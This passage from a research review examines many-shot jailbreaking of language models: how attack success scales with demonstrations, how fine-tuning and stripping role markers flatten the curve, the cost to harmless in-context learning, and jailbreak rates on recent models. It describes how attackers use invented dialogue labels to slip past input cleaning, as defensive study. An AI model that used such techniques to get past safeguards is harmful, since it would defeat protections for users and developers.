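But the comparison varied more than the training. Wolf and colleagues separated the sentences with line breaks for the base model and with turn markers for the chat model, since those markers mean nothing special to a base model. A chat model learns to treat text differently on either side of a marker, so the formatting alone could have raised the estimate of β. The bad copies also came from different starting models. It would take a controlled experiment to tell how much of the fivefold difference is due to training.

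Even if it is right, it doesn't contradict an unchanged exponent. In the two-persona mixture, multiplying β by five has the same effect as using five times as many demonstrations. A power law then changes from C·n^(−α) to C·(5n)^(−α), which divides the intercept by 5^α, or about 2.2 if α is 0.5, and leaves the exponent alone. The exponent therefore doesn't measure the evidence per shot. Training could raise the intercept by reducing the prior and lower it by increasing β. Since Anil and colleagues measured a rise, any increase in β in Claude must have had the weaker effect.

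The estimate is harder to reconcile with Arora and colleagues' conclusion that training changes only the prior. In their law, the evidence per shot depends on how often each hypothesis produces the demonstrated reply and how efficiently the model uses each example. At least one of those would have to change for β to grow fivefold.

### Training that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery did lower the exponent. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mix of many-shot attacks, ordinary conversations and number sequences for the model to continue. Each attack ended with a refusal or a polite answer, and the model learned only from that final reply.

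They combined this with input cleaning, in which the software around the model removes the official role markers from a user's text. Anyone who includes an invented dialogue then has to use other labels, which the model has not learned to treat as marking real turns. To prepare the model for such labels, half of the attacks in the fine-tuning data used them.

Fine-tuning alone changed the slope for insults from −0.013 to +0.001. On two sets of harmful requests outside the training data, the slopes ended at +0.002 and +0.010, so extra demonstrations made a harmful reply slightly less likely. On the remaining set, which came from the same source as the training data, the slope was shallower than before but still negative, at −0.011. The replies changed much more visibly. The table gives the share of replies to the longest prompts that two language models judged inappropriate, as a range where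 they disagreed.

| Test | Original model | Cleaning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 96–97% | 54–73% | 0–3% | 1–2% |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 44–46% | 1% | 2% | 2–3% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21–22% | 0% | 4% | 0–1% |

Input cleaning had its weakest effect on insults, where it raised the NLL but left the slope at −0.013. Anil and colleagues reported a similar pattern for ordinary training, though input cleaning does not change the model.

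Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their different result to including attacks with invented labels in the fine-tuning data. They report that without those examples, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. They also suspect that cleaning worked as well as it did partly because an 8-billion-parameter model is poor at understanding unfamiliar labels. A larger model might work out who is speaking from such labels, which would make cleaning less effective.

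The length of the training prompts is another likely reason. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 demonstrations for insults and 49 for harmful requests, and tested on no more than 48. Their test attacks were therefore no longer than the longest training prompts, whereas Anil and colleagues tested at three times the training length. On the first set of harmful requests, Ackerman and Panickssery extrapolate that failures would begin at around 256 shots, which would need about four times the model's 8,192-token window. For that set, the defence may again only delay failure, though by a large number of shots.

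#### The cost to harmless learning

If many-shot jailbreaking is just in-context learning, a defence that stops it might also damage harmless in-context learning. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this with up to 64 examples of a puzzle in which the model had to turn strings of ones and zeros into the words "odds" and "evens". The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original. It also refused fewer harmless requests that merely looked dangerous, and its average score on a standard conversation test fell from 7.85 to 7.73, which is well within chance.

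The fine-tuned model did worse in long, harmless conversations. The judges found nothing inappropriate in its replies, but when they saw both models' replies side by side, they preferred the original's by more than two to one. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. The researchers suggest that including more ordinary conversations in the training data might fix this.

A single puzzle is a narrow test of in-context learning, especially since the training data included number sequences to preserve that ability. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that complying with harmful requests and doing harmless tasks must rely on one mechanism that training can only weaken as a whole. The model evidently learned to follow some patterns in its context and not others.

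#### What a flat curve means for personas

The simulator account is consistent with a flat curve. Suppose training creates a character who refuses after any number of bad replies attributed to an assistant. These demonstrations are as likely in a conversation with this character as with a compliant assistant, so adding more of them doesn't change the odds between the two, and the NLL stays at the level set by the priors.

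But this explanation fits badly with the claim that training only selects among existing personas. A speaker who gives fifty harmful answers in a row and then refuses the next must be rare in human writing. Training a model to produce one looks more like teaching something new, as does the recovery training of Qi and colleagues, which reached beyond the first few tokens of a reply. The account also doesn't explain why this character emerged in Llama but not in Claude, whose targeted training also included refusals after harmful demonstrations.

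In an appendix, Ackerman and Panickssery describe adding vectors to the model's internal states to mark text as coming from the user or the assistant. The vectors either failed to stop the attacks or disrupted ordinary use of the context, and training the model with them worked no better than fine-tuning alone. If demonstrations succeed because the model treats them as its own past behaviour, correct labels should have helped. The failure is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the model may never have learned what the vectors meant.

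Another attempt trained the model to predict the fake assistant's bad replies inside the user's message as well as the final refusal, to help it better distinguish real turns from fake ones. This worked better and flattened the slopes substantially, but the researchers abandoned the method because the model might have been learning to misbehave.

### Newer models and the filters around them

A test of a deployed chatbot measures the surrounding software as well as the model. A filter can block a prompt before the model answers, and a system message can add safety instructions. These layers may protect users well without changing the intercept or exponent of the underlying model's curve.

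*For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) lists many-shot prompting among the attacks that use fixed templates, and notes that many such attacks have become ineffective on the newest models as alignment research has progressed. But a failed attack alone doesn't show whether the model refused or a filter stopped the prompt, so it gives little information about the model's own curve.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes tests of the model, Anthropic reports that the system message affected how the model handled harmful requests. The model handled them better on claude.ai, where the system message contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system message. This was true for both single requests and multi-turn conversations. In the multi-turn tests, Opus 5 behaved much like its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but gave fewer failed or borderline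 replies to questions about election integrity.

In multi-turn tests of this kind, the model's own refusals stay in the conversation and help it keep refusing. A model could therefore improve on these tests without becoming more resistant to demonstrations, so the tests cannot replace a many-shot test.

A new version is not necessarily safer than the last. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using four families of automated attack. Among the prompts each model answered, an adaptive search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on its successor, Fable 5.1. For single-message persuasion, the rates were 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%, respectively.

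If training changed only a general prior for harmful compliance, we would expect the log odds of both attacks to shift by similar amounts. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, they rose by about 0.25 for the search and 2.7 for persuasion. The comparison is rough, because a search makes many attempts at each request and each model answered a different set of prompts. But the large gap suggests that training affects resistance to particular kinds of context, not just the overall weight of a compliant persona.

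Demonstrations also still affect some recent models. Zhang and colleagues found an effect in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, though eight shots are too few to show whether the curve keeps its slope over hundreds. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave reckless advice less often as prompts grew longer. This could be a sign of training against long attacks, but neither study compared a model before and after such training.

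Outside researchers often can't make that measurement on commercial models because they need the probability the model assigns to a reply the researchers choose, and some developers don't provide it. Anil and colleagues had to leave Google DeepMind's models out of their comparison for this reason.
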